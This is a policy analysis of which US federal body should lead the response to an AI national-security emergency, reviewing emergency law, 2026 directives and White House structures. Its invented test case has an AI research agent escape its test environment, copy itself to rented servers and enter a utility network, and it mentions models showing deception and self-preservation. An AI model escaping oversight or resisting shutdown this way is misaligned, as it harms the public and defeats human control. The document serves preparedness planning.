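# Who should lead the US government's response to an AI national-security emergency

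## What a lead agency does in a federal emergency

When an emergency in the United States involves several federal departments, one of them usually coordinates the whole federal response as the "lead federal agency". Decades-old laws and plans establish who leads after a hurricane or an oil spill, but no public document does so for a national-security emergency that an advanced AI system causes or threatens to cause. The main candidates are the National Security Council (the President's forum for national-security policy), the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and a group of agencies sharing the lead.

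The government needs a lead agency because Congress gives each department its own legal powers and money for particular purposes, and those limits normally prevent one cabinet secretary from directing another department's work. Robert Roller, a planning chief at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), explains in the journal Domestic Preparedness that this is rarely a problem. Departments do their own jobs, and when they need each other's help, they sign agreements and repay the cost under the Economy Act. It becomes a problem in a large incident that no single department has the powers to handle.

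Naming an agency as lead makes it responsible for coordination, which means bringing other agencies to a shared plan, but does not give it the power of direction, which means ordering them to act. Under the first edition of FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), agencies usually coordinate through a Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body of senior officials from the agencies responding to one incident. Its members agree on tasks and share what they know, but none can give orders outside their own chain of command. An agency commands at the scene only if a statute gives it that power, the incident is on its own property, or a state or local authority has handed the power over. For example, a statute allows the Coast Guard to take command of an oil spill, and the Forest Service can take command of a fire in a national forest because the forest is federal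 land.

An agency can still get a lot done by coordinating other agencies, even if they don't have to obey it. In 2014, when large numbers of unaccompanied children arrived at the southwest border, President Obama had FEMA coordinate the response while the border agency and the health department kept the main roles. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) reports that FEMA's administrator, Craig Fugate, told senators at the time that FEMA could bring all the agencies together and could use interagency agreements to move money to an agency that had the capability but no funding for the job.

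### The Stafford Act and its limits

The Stafford Act comes closest to letting one agency direct others. Under it, the President can declare a disaster or emergency, which makes disaster funds available and lets FEMA give other agencies "mission assignments", specific pieces of disaster work paid for by the federal Disaster Relief Fund. The President also appoints a federal coordinating officer to organize the response on the ground. Most federal financial aid after disasters comes from FEMA under this Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies*, so it matters a good deal whether an incident qualifies. Even after a declaration, FEMA planners assume that an agency's existing legal duties will affect how much work it can take on.

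An AI emergency might not qualify for a declaration under the Stafford Act. The Act provides for two kinds, and since 1988 a "major disaster" has meant a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. An AI system running on servers is none of those things, although a fire or explosion it caused could be. The definition of an "emergency" is much broader, covering any occasion on which the President decides that state and local efforts need federal help to save lives, to protect property and public health, or to avert a catastrophe. On its face, that would include an AI system threatening a power grid. But the help is meant to supplement what states and cities are already doing, and a state would not normally be searching rented servers for copies of a model.

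Past requests give some idea of how presidents use this discretion. The Congressional Research Service records several refusals after accidents that people or machines caused:

- In 1989 President George H. W. Bush turned down Alaska's request for an emergency declaration after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled roughly 11 million gallons of crude oil. The mayor of Valdez told a House subcommittee that the reason was that the disaster was manmade.
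- In 1996 President Clinton refused New York a major disaster declaration after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island.
- President Biden refused Ohio one after a train carrying hazardous materials derailed at East Palestine in 2023. The railroad, Norfolk Southern, agreed to pay for the cleanup.

A wealthy AI developer could easily end up in Norfolk Southern's position. But these cases are weak evidence of how often presidents refuse, because the researchers looked for incidents that had ended without a declaration. By contrast, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 received an emergency declaration and then a major disaster declaration, and COVID-19 led to the first nationwide emergency declaration that a President issued unilaterally. So the law allows for a declaration in an AI emergency, but planners could not count on getting one.

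The nearest precedent involving computers is the federal response to the Y2K bug, which many feared would make programs that stored years as two digits fail on January 1, 2000. President Clinton set up a council in February 1998 to coordinate the federal effort, and FEMA chaired its working group on emergency services. The Congressional Research Service found no request for a Stafford Act declaration. Y2K is therefore a precedent for organizing a response without the Act, but the government had almost two years' notice and knew the exact date.

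### Two presidential directives

For incidents outside the Stafford Act, the rules come mostly from presidents. The older of the two main directives is the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003), which President George W. Bush issued as the new Department of Homeland Security was opening. It makes the Secretary of Homeland Security "the principal Federal official for domestic incident management". The Secretary must coordinate the federal government's resources in a terrorist attack, major disaster or other emergency if any one of these conditions holds:

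- a federal agency acting under its own authority has asked for the Secretary's help;
- the incident has overwhelmed state and local authorities, and they have asked for federal help;
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved in the response;
- the President has told the Secretary to take charge.

Read literally, the condition about more than one agency would cover nearly every serious incident, making Homeland Security the default lead for most of them. But the same directive greatly limits that role. Other departments keep all their legal powers. The Attorney General leads criminal investigations of terrorism, the Secretary of Defense keeps command of military forces, and the Secretary of State coordinates the international side. Bush also specified that the directive gives no White House assistant the authority to issue orders to departments. All departments must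 cooperate with the Secretary of Homeland Security, but as Roller points out in Domestic Preparedness, the Secretary gets no power to issue mission assignments or direct other departments.

In practice, the default has weakened. Roller finds that there was confusion over the Secretary's role during both Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the H1N1 flu pandemic in 2009. Between 2009 and when Roller wrote, almost twenty years after the directive, no Secretary of Homeland Security took overall responsibility for a major incident outside the department's core work.

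President Obama signed the other directive, Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44), in November 2016. It applies only outside the Stafford Act and creates no new legal powers, but it describes the lead agency's job. A lead federal agency has to appoint a senior official to run its response, decide which agencies need to take part and how closely, and set objectives and priorities. It also has to look for gaps, coordinate with states, tribes, territories, companies and charities, and keep incident reports circulating. The agency is also the main spokesperson to the people affected and to the public.

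An agency becomes the lead when the President designates it or the agencies involved agree to recognize it. According to Domestic Preparedness, the thinking behind PPD-44 is that a single cabinet secretary should be accountable, and that the lead should go to the agency with the most statutory authority for that kind of incident rather than to Homeland Security by default. This works well for an oil spill but less well when Congress has not written a statute with the hazard in mind. FEMA planners acknowledge that in novel incidents the legal authorities may be "overlapping, complicated, and/or uncertain". The President may then pick one lead, and the other agencies keep using their own powers in coordination with it.

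A lead agency can borrow FEMA's incident managers, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it must reimburse FEMA, and that FEMA may scale its help up or down to protect its own statutory work. A small technical office that became the lead would have to find the money to pay for this help.

Obama left HSPD-5 in force, so the two directives overlap. If the President names Homeland Security as lead, both apply, and they set different expectations for the lead and those supporting it. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service still treated both as current guidance, alongside the National Response Framework (NRF), the government's general guide to responding to all kinds of emergencies. Meanwhile, presidential policy has moved toward giving states more responsibility. President Trump wrote in *Executive Order 14239* (2025) that preparedness works best when state and local governments,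 and even individuals, own and manage it. It is hard to see which state would be responsible for an emergency involving an AI system spread over servers in several countries.

### What would count as an AI national-security emergency

Such an emergency could take four rather different forms, and each points toward a different part of the government.

One kind of emergency is an AI-enabled attack, in which people use an AI system to do harm. In tests by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, four major chatbots generated plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the power grid (Carey, 2026, *GAO: AI-generated attack plans raise preparedness questions for first responders*). The tests produced only plans, but if somebody carried one out, the response would be much like the response to any other terrorist or cyber attack, with the Attorney General leading the investigation.

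Another case is the theft of a powerful model. A model's "weights" are the numbers it has learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to strengthen security around weights and training techniques. A theft may have no visible victims on the day it happens. The danger is what the thief does later, so the response would probably begin as counterintelligence work.

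In a loss of control, human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. Somani and colleagues list warning signs that researchers have found in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...*, reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half the respondents were serving or had served in the Defense Department. Surveys like this measure concern and can't establish the real odds. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (part of Commerce), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, part of Homeland Security) recommend ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and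 reporting such incidents, which Townsend (2026) described in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

The remaining form is AI-driven AI research, in which a company sets AI agents to work on improving AI and new models arrive faster than its staff can test or secure them. The government would have to act on a forecast, before anything has broken or anyone is hurt, and none of the disaster rules above were really written for that.

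It is not obvious how bad any of these has to be before it becomes a national emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. For cyber incidents, the government has a rough yardstick. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, by Matthews, describes the six-level severity scale in a draft response plan that CISA released in December 2024. The bottom level, white, is for unconfirmed or insignificant incidents. At level three, orange, officials expect a measurable effect on national security, public safety or the economy. Level five, black, means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. An attack on the grid is easier to place on this scale than a stolen model. Runaway research might not register at all, because the scale measures consequences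 and there would not be any yet.

### The test case

An invented case makes it easier to compare the proposed leads, because each of them has to deal with the same events.

On a Friday evening, an AI developer reports to the government that one of its internal AI research agents has left its test environment. The agent is now running on rented servers, some in the United States and some abroad. It has also entered a utility's computer network.

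This is a loss of control, and the rules do not designate a single leader. The President could declare an emergency under the Stafford Act, but there has been no fire, flood or explosion, and no governor has asked for help. Under HSPD-5, the Secretary of Homeland Security should be coordinating as soon as a second agency is substantially involved, probably the same night. PPD-44's reasoning would give the lead to the agency with the most statutory authority over runaway AI systems, but it is far from clear which agency that is. The break-in at the utility is also a cyber incident, and PPD-41 (White House, 2016) set up several lead agencies for significant cyber incidents.

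Whoever leads, the government has five jobs to do.

1. Receive the warning. Someone has to take the developer's call on a Friday evening, understand what it means, and reach the people who can act. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider making such reports mandatory, and that they open channels for employees of AI developers to raise the alarm themselves.

2. Assess the model. Officials need to know what the agent can do, how many copies are running, and whether it is likely to damage the utility or is only using its computers. Most of the evidence sits with the developer. According to Somani and colleagues, detection now depends on developers' own testing and monitoring, with little outside validation, and a model may behave differently in a test from how it behaves in use.

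3. Stop the agent, or compel others to stop it. The developer can shut down its own machines. The rented servers belong to other companies, some of them beyond the reach of American law. The difference between coordination and direction matters most here, since a lead agency could have every relevant department on one call and still lack the power to make a cloud company switch anything off. Time matters too: Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

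4. Protect the victims. The utility needs help getting the agent out of its network while keeping its service running. If the service fails, hospitals and households need help as well. This is the most familiar of the jobs. State and local authorities normally have the initial responsibility, and FEMA knows how to support them.

5. Speak to the public and to allies. PPD-44 gives the public role to the lead agency, while HSPD-5 leaves international coordination with the Secretary of State. Both would be busy by Saturday morning, because the countries hosting the foreign servers would want to hear from Washington before they read about it in the news.

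## Who holds which AI security job in Washington today

Several federal agencies now have formal jobs in AI security, but President Trump has not publicly put any of them in charge of responding to an AI emergency. Most of the current division of work comes from two documents Trump signed in the first week of June 2026. A White House task force followed in October.

Both June documents came after the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities alarmed senior officials. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, describes how quickly roles shifted. Treasury had hardly been involved in AI policy six months earlier, but on the day of the announcement Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks. He then pushed for faster action to protect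 banks and other critical infrastructure. Horizon attributes the current division of roles to AI's effect on hacking in particular, and expects other agencies to become more involved if AI causes a similar shock in biology.

### Software flaws and model testing

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. It directs Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with any AI companies and infrastructure operators that want to join. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software security flaws so that several organizations don't all scan the same program. It also checks that reported flaws are real and decides which ones need patching first. Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director (Sean Cairncross, the President's cybersecurity adviser), CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA),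 the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

In the test case, the clearinghouse could help if the agent got into the utility through a flaw in widely used software, because other utilities would need the same patch. But Trump did not give the clearinghouse the job of finding the agent or shutting it down. The clearinghouse may also lack money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds, and that Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027. Treasury has an office that coordinates responses to cyber incidents, but according to Horizon it works on the security of the financial sector, which does not include utilities.

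The order also sets up a way for the government to test advanced models before release. Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly design a classified benchmark that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations, and set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the President's science adviser, the CISA director and Cairncross.

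The same three agencies design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing would qualify as a covered model. If it would, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Trump specified that these provisions do not authorize a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to join, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks.

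The Commerce Department has only a small role in this. The three agencies must consult it, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on the benchmark and the framework. Its small role surprised some observers because CAISI, NIST's testing office, already had voluntary agreements with the leading developers.

This system might not have covered the escaped agent in the test case. The government gets its 30 days of access before a release, and the agent was an internal research tool that the developer may never have planned to release. The company could have volunteered it for testing but had no duty to. The benchmark also measures how well a model can attack computer systems, not whether it stays under human control. So on Friday evening, NSA might have detailed records of the agent's hacking skills or might never have heard of it. Even detailed records might not help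 officials predict what the agent would do next.

CISA's other work under the order is closer to emergency response. It must issue directives to speed up the cyber defense of civilian federal agencies, and help states, cities and infrastructure operators, including local utilities, get access to security tools. The directives bind only federal agencies, so CISA could not use one to make the utility disconnect a server. CISA must consult the President's national security adviser on this work, and the order mentions the adviser nowhere else. The Congressional Research Service also lists the National Security Council here, but Trump named only the adviser. The order does not mention the Department of Energy, which would have an obvious interest in an attack on a utility.

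The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That duty fits an AI-enabled attack well. In the test case, though, nobody told the agent to enter the utility's network, and it isn't clear whom prosecutors would charge.

### The military and intelligence agencies

The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about getting the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Trump signed it on June 5. Its 15 addressees include the Secretaries of Defense ("Secretary of War" in the memorandum), Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury, but not the Secretary of Commerce.

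The omission reverses the policy in National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden White House issued in October 2024 and NSPM-11 replaced. Under that memorandum, the Commerce office now called CAISI was the government's main point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary safety and security testing. NSPM-11 instead gave Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA 120 days, until October 3, to build partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, practicing attacks on AI systems together, vetting company staff and strengthening the security of data centers.

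These partnerships are most relevant to the theft of a powerful model, where the government would want to know the company's security staff beforehand. They might also help in a loss of control, since officials would at least have people to call. However, NSPM-11 does not require any company to take part or specify which of the four partners a company should contact first. Agencies have to coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable".

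Trump spread several other useful jobs across the same agencies:

- NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, with the Secretary of Defense, write standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and a joint strategy for managing its risks. Homeland Security, Energy and Treasury contribute to the strategy, and the national security adviser reviews it before publication.
- The Director of National Intelligence gives priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI. The State Department then plans how to share the findings with allies.
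- Energy helps plan new high-security computing facilities and a test range for national-security AI, and applies AI to national-security work through its Genesis Mission, a program for using AI in science.
- The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civilian workforce, starts setting up a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on when it needs them.

The reserve could be very valuable on a weekend when a handful of officials are trying to understand an unfamiliar system. But the memorandum's 120-day deadline required the office only to "initiate efforts" to establish it.

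NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but its public text never uses the term again and gives nobody the job. The definition covers preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems". It fits the test case poorly because it is mainly about AI systems that break or leak. It does include technical malfunctions, but an agent that copies itself to rented servers and gets into a utility may be working without any malfunction or loss of performance.

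Trump ordered a classified annex to the memorandum within 90 days, by September 3. The annex may name a lead for AI incidents, which would explain why the public text defines a term it doesn't use, though the definition may also be left over from an earlier draft. A secret assignment would do little to help a developer in an emergency unless someone had already told the company whom to call.

One of NSPM-11's policies could make a shutdown harder. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or by other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppose the escaped agent runs on a model that the military also uses, and the developer wants to switch that model off everywhere while it looks for the fault. The developer might first need the Defense Department's approval. According to the Council on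 Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must also end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A company that had just been through a dispute like those that preceded the policy might hesitate to pull a model on its own authority.

An amendment proposed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would direct the Defense Department to plan how to coordinate with AI developers, operators of large computing clusters and other officials in an acute crisis, and to identify gaps in its own authorities. This is close to what the test case calls for, though it would cover only one department.

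### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, using "super intelligence" as his new name for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) also lists the Vice President, the Defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as members. Neither report names the head of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy.

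This task force looks more like a lead for an AI emergency than any other body described so far. Trump assigned it to coordinate the federal effort on AI, and its leaders can reach the President without going through another department. But Trump described that effort as keeping America ahead in AI while protecting and improving people's lives, a much broader job than responding to an emergency. He also had not explained what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Clayton said it would review current law and consider what steps Congress might take.

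The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day deadline, which falls in mid-February 2027. By then the task force has to produce a report that covers the risks and opportunities of AI and determines what the federal government is responsible for. Until it does, the government's own position is that its responsibilities are still an open question. A charter can organize the powers that the members' departments already have, but only Congress can add new legal powers over companies.

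At the same meeting, the leaders commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that Sacks co-chairs. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which appears to include loss of control. Another is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and the third is biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

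The most practical work so far concerns the first job in the test case, receiving the warning. Michael is building a system for AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies at a meeting that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not discuss any new laws or rules there, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

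Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, wrote on October 7 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the task force and the companies could work out notification procedures together for major security incidents. Nguyen cited recent OpenAI incidents as examples, including one that compromised the tech company Hugging Face. These incidents happened while the government was still deciding how it should be notified.

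For now, the task force depends heavily on AI companies' cooperation. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the White House accord of September 29, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary safety commitments. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Vice President used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Nguyen expects Clayton to let the companies form a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that would set safety and incident-response standards for its own members. Clayton oversaw the one for stockbrokers as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

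On December 3 the White House said that the six companies that signed the accord had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Good auditors might notice a weak test environment before an agent escapes from it, but they would have no role in catching the agent afterwards. A developer that had not signed the accord would not have to hire auditors.

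### Earlier plans for incident response

The administration had already addressed AI incidents in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan recommended three steps on incident response. NIST, including CAISI, would work with industry to include AI in the standards and tools that incident-response teams use. CISA would update its playbooks for cyber incidents to take account of AI systems, and agencies' security chiefs would have to consult their chief AI officers. Defense, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence would encourage people to share information about flaws in AI systems.

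The same plan called for a center, led by Homeland Security, where infrastructure operators could share information about AI security threats. Eleven months later, Trump gave Treasury the lead on the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The two jobs differ but overlap enough that a utility might be unsure which department to deal with.

For the first step, NIST held a workshop in May 2026. In related work with NSA and CISA, it recommends ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents. A utility that had followed them would probably notice the agent sooner and know which records to keep. But the plan largely treats an AI incident as a cyber incident with some extra features, which an agency's existing security team could handle with better guidance. The test case involves several companies and at least two countries, so no single team could run the response.

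### The five jobs

The biggest gap is in stopping the agent. The FBI leads federal investigations of cyber intrusions, so it would probably be in touch with the utility and the cloud companies early. Commerce showed in June 2026 that it can act against a particular model when it used export controls to restrict foreign access to one. But neither the June documents nor the announcements about the task force give anyone the job of getting a cloud company to shut down servers that an escaped agent is using.

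CISA would be mainly responsible for protecting the utility. It has lost about a third of its staff in a year. The clearinghouse could help with patches, and FEMA could support the state if the power went out.

The State Department would handle foreign governments. NSPM-11 assigns it only to share findings about threats from foreign AI, but in this scenario it would have to explain to other countries why an American AI agent was running on their servers. When Horizon wrote its guide, Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. If he still held both jobs, he would be calling allies and advising the President on Saturday morning.

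The table sets out who would have each job if the test case happened in December 2026.

| Job | Who holds it | Who shares it | What nobody has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the warning | Emil Michael, who is building the reporting system for the Super Intelligence Force | NSA, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, through any partnerships with developers | A publicly named contact for emergencies, with a duty to alert other agencies |
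| Assess the model | NSA, for cyber capabilities | Treasury and CISA on the benchmark; NIST as a consulted agency | The job of judging, during an incident, whether a model is out of control |
| Stop the agent or compel others to | Unassigned | The developer, on its own machines; the FBI, as investigator | The job of getting cloud companies to shut servers down |
| Protect the victims | CISA, for the utility's network | Treasury's clearinghouse for patches; FEMA and the state if services fail | Little, though these agencies have no common lead |
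| Speak to the public and to allies | State, for allies | The White House | A main public spokesperson, until someone becomes the lead agency |

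## The case for the National Security Council or another White House lead

The first argument for a White House lead is that an AI emergency would involve many parts of the government. The test case alone would draw in the FBI, CISA, the intelligence agencies, the State Department and perhaps Commerce, and no single department has powers in all their areas.

The departments would also disagree. Investigators might want to leave the agent running for a few hours to trace its copies, while CISA might want it off the utility's network immediately. The Defense Department might object to shutting down a model that its forces use. A lead agency can't settle such disputes, because it has no power to direct other departments. The President usually can, because cabinet secretaries work for the President. But the President can't give a department powers that Congress has withheld.

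Poor coordination between departments can cause problems even without an emergency. In early 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration closed the airspace over El Paso because Homeland Security and the Pentagon had deployed new anti-drone technology without coordinating. Kelly Adams-Smith, who helped manage the NSC's committees from 2011 to 2013, argues in the Foreign Service Journal that a proper NSC process could have prevented this.

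Supporters of a White House lead can add that the White House already receives classified warnings. Watch officers staff its Situation Room day and night and can reach the President. If the White House learns of an emergency early and only the President can make the departments act together, it seems natural to put the lead there.

But this argument mainly shows that the President must be able to settle disputes quickly. Hurricanes also involve many departments, and FEMA usually coordinates the response without a White House official in charge. In Britain, ministers can settle disputes in COBR while a lead department manages the emergency. The case for a White House lead depends on how often the departments would need a presidential decision. If an AI agent were copying itself from server to server, they might need several on the first night, and passing each dispute up from a lead department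 would slow the response. If they needed only one or two decisions, a department could lead and take those disputes to the President.

### How the NSC makes decisions in a crisis

The President chairs the NSC itself, which has a staff and several layers of committees beneath it. The modern committee structure dates from 1989, according to Curlee (2026), in *The Purge*. Julia Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programs until the White House removed her in April 2025. The Trump administration's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025) kept the four levels:

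1. Policy coordination committees do the daily work. Officials, mostly assistant secretaries, meet under a chair from the NSC staff and draft options. In the test case they would compare what each agency knew about the agent and what each could do about it.
2. The Deputies Committee brings together the second-ranking officials of the main departments, under the principal deputy national security adviser. They check that the options are ready for a decision, and later whether departments have carried the decision out.
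3. The Principals Committee brings cabinet members together under the national security adviser, without the President. It can set priorities and issue guidance only by consensus, which means that every voting member present supports the same option or abstains.
4. The full NSC takes up whatever the principals could not agree on, and the President decides.

Officials traditionally settle each question by consensus at the lowest level they can. Harvard's Belfer Center explains that this lets the President choose from well-prepared options and gives every department with a stake an equal chance to be heard. The consensus rule also helps in an emergency because a secretary's objection sends the decision up to the President, so the secretary can't block it for long.

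Trump's memorandum doesn't require every question to go through the lower committees first, so the national security adviser could call the principals together on Friday night. The principals would then lack the analysis that those committees normally prepare. Curlee gives an example from 2025, when senior officials discussed a strike on the Houthis in a group chat on the messaging app Signal. The transcript contained no mention of legal review or of intelligence on how the Houthis or Iran would respond.

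In an AI emergency, it might be unclear who should chair the NSC meeting. The homeland security adviser runs the NSC instead of the national security adviser when it deals with homeland security, and the two advisers agree in advance which topics fall into that category. Secretary of State Marco Rubio is the national security adviser, and Curlee identifies Stephen Miller as the homeland security adviser. The foreign servers would be a reason for Rubio to chair, while the utility would be a reason to choose Miller, whose side of the NSC, Curlee reports, has also been handling cyber issues. Unless they had settled this beforehand, the White House would have the same trouble deciding who leads as the agencies do.

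The Secretary of Commerce is not a regular member of the NSC, and the Secretary of Homeland Security is a member only when it meets on homeland security. Rubio could invite either of them, but if no one thought to include Commerce, the meeting would lack the department that has CAISI's model testers and administers export controls.

### Three versions of a White House lead

The simplest White House option would be to put the national security adviser and the NSC staff in charge. They already know how to call meetings, circulate decisions and check that departments are acting on them. HSPD-5 gives White House assistants no authority of their own over departments, so the adviser would have to rely on the President's.

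The NSC staff may not be the White House's AI experts, though. According to Horizon, reporting suggests that the NSC's cyber staff were not central to drafting the June executive order. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which has only a few dozen people, reportedly did much of the work. Horizon also warns that power in the White House is somewhat informal and can shift quickly. The right person for a company to call could therefore change within months.

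Another option is a coordinator with no other job. The main precedent is from the Ebola epidemic. On September 30, 2014, officials confirmed the first case diagnosed in the United States, in Dallas, and two nurses who had cared for the patient then caught the disease. Lisa Monaco, President Obama's homeland security adviser, was coordinating the response alongside her counterterrorism work. On October 17, Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents, as Ebola response coordinator. Klain reported to Monaco and to Susan Rice, the national security adviser. Federal health agencies kept their medical role at home, and the foreign aid agency and the military continued their work in West Africa.

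Klain's job was to get departments working together, though critics objected that he had no medical background. A President could choose an AI coordinator for the same ability to work across departments and leave the technical judgments to NSA and CAISI. Klain's effect is hard to judge because only a handful of people in the United States had Ebola and doctors already knew how to contain it. He was appointed more than two weeks after the Dallas diagnosis. An AI coordinator would need to be in place before the emergency, with a deputy who could take over at night.

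The last version would use the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, so Trump would not have to create anything new. The intelligence agencies would also be well placed to find copies of the agent on foreign servers. In *After Mythos*, the think tank IAPS proposes a narrower job for Clayton's office than leading the response. The office would help develop warning signs that AI capabilities are approaching dangerous levels, and work with the NSC to link those signs to particular responses, such as stronger export controls.

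Clayton's position on the NSC is weak for someone who might lead the response. Under Trump's 2025 memorandum, the Director of National Intelligence attends the NSC and the Principals Committee only as a non-voting adviser. If Clayton and the Secretary of Defense disagreed about shutting down a model, only the Secretary would have a vote. Clayton could still appeal to Trump or Wiles through the task force, but Rubio might be bringing the same dispute to Trump through the NSC.

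### What CNAS proposed

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends a permanent interagency working group on AI and national security. The NSC and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would lead it jointly. The group would work out in advance which powers the government could use against particular AI risks and how to get decisions to senior officials. It would also report regularly to Congress.

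The proposed group would prepare policy but would not run the response to an emergency. CNAS also wants the government to make CAISI its "interagency lead for AI risks", so supporters of a Commerce lead can cite the same report. The proposal would still help any lead, because officials would go into an emergency with some idea of their options. It would be less useful for settling disputes, since the group's two leaders could disagree.

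### Too few people, and too much else to do

Congress limits the NSC's professional staff to 200, a cap it set after complaints that President Obama's NSC was too large and too involved in operations. The NSC also has good reason to stay out of field operations. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, members of its staff secretly helped sell arms to Iran and send the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. President Reagan then accepted a commission's recommendation to bar the staff from operational roles.

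Supporters can reply that the lead's job is to coordinate, so NSC staff would not need to visit the utility or search servers themselves. That is a fair answer about fieldwork, but the coordination that PPD-44 expects is also a lot of work. Someone would have to do it around the clock, possibly for weeks, while the rest of the NSC's work continued.

The NSC has fewer people to lead a response than it used to. In May 2025, Axios reported that Trump and Rubio were cutting its staff of 350 by about half and moving many of its powers to the State and Defense Departments (*Scoop*, 2025). Curlee counts fewer than 50 policy experts by June 2025, compared with roughly 100 to 200 under most recent presidents. The White House began hiring again later that year (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025), so we can't infer from the 2025 low point how many people would be available in December 2026.

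The lack of regular meetings may matter more than the size of the staff. Curlee wrote in July 2026 that regular meetings of assistant secretaries had never resumed after Trump's first weeks in office, although cabinet members still met. If that is still true, the bottom level of the committee system, which would draft the options in an AI emergency, is barely working. Officials could still call an emergency meeting, but they might hardly know the people they were working with.

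The White House sees the smaller NSC as an improvement. In *Inside Trump's Shake-Up of the National Security Council*, an official told The Daily Signal that it was more nimble and efficient. Another official told NOTUS that experts routinely brief Trump, who has chaired several NSC meetings. A small group could certainly reach a decision faster. It is harder to work out what a decision would do before the President makes it, and then to get a dozen agencies to carry it out.

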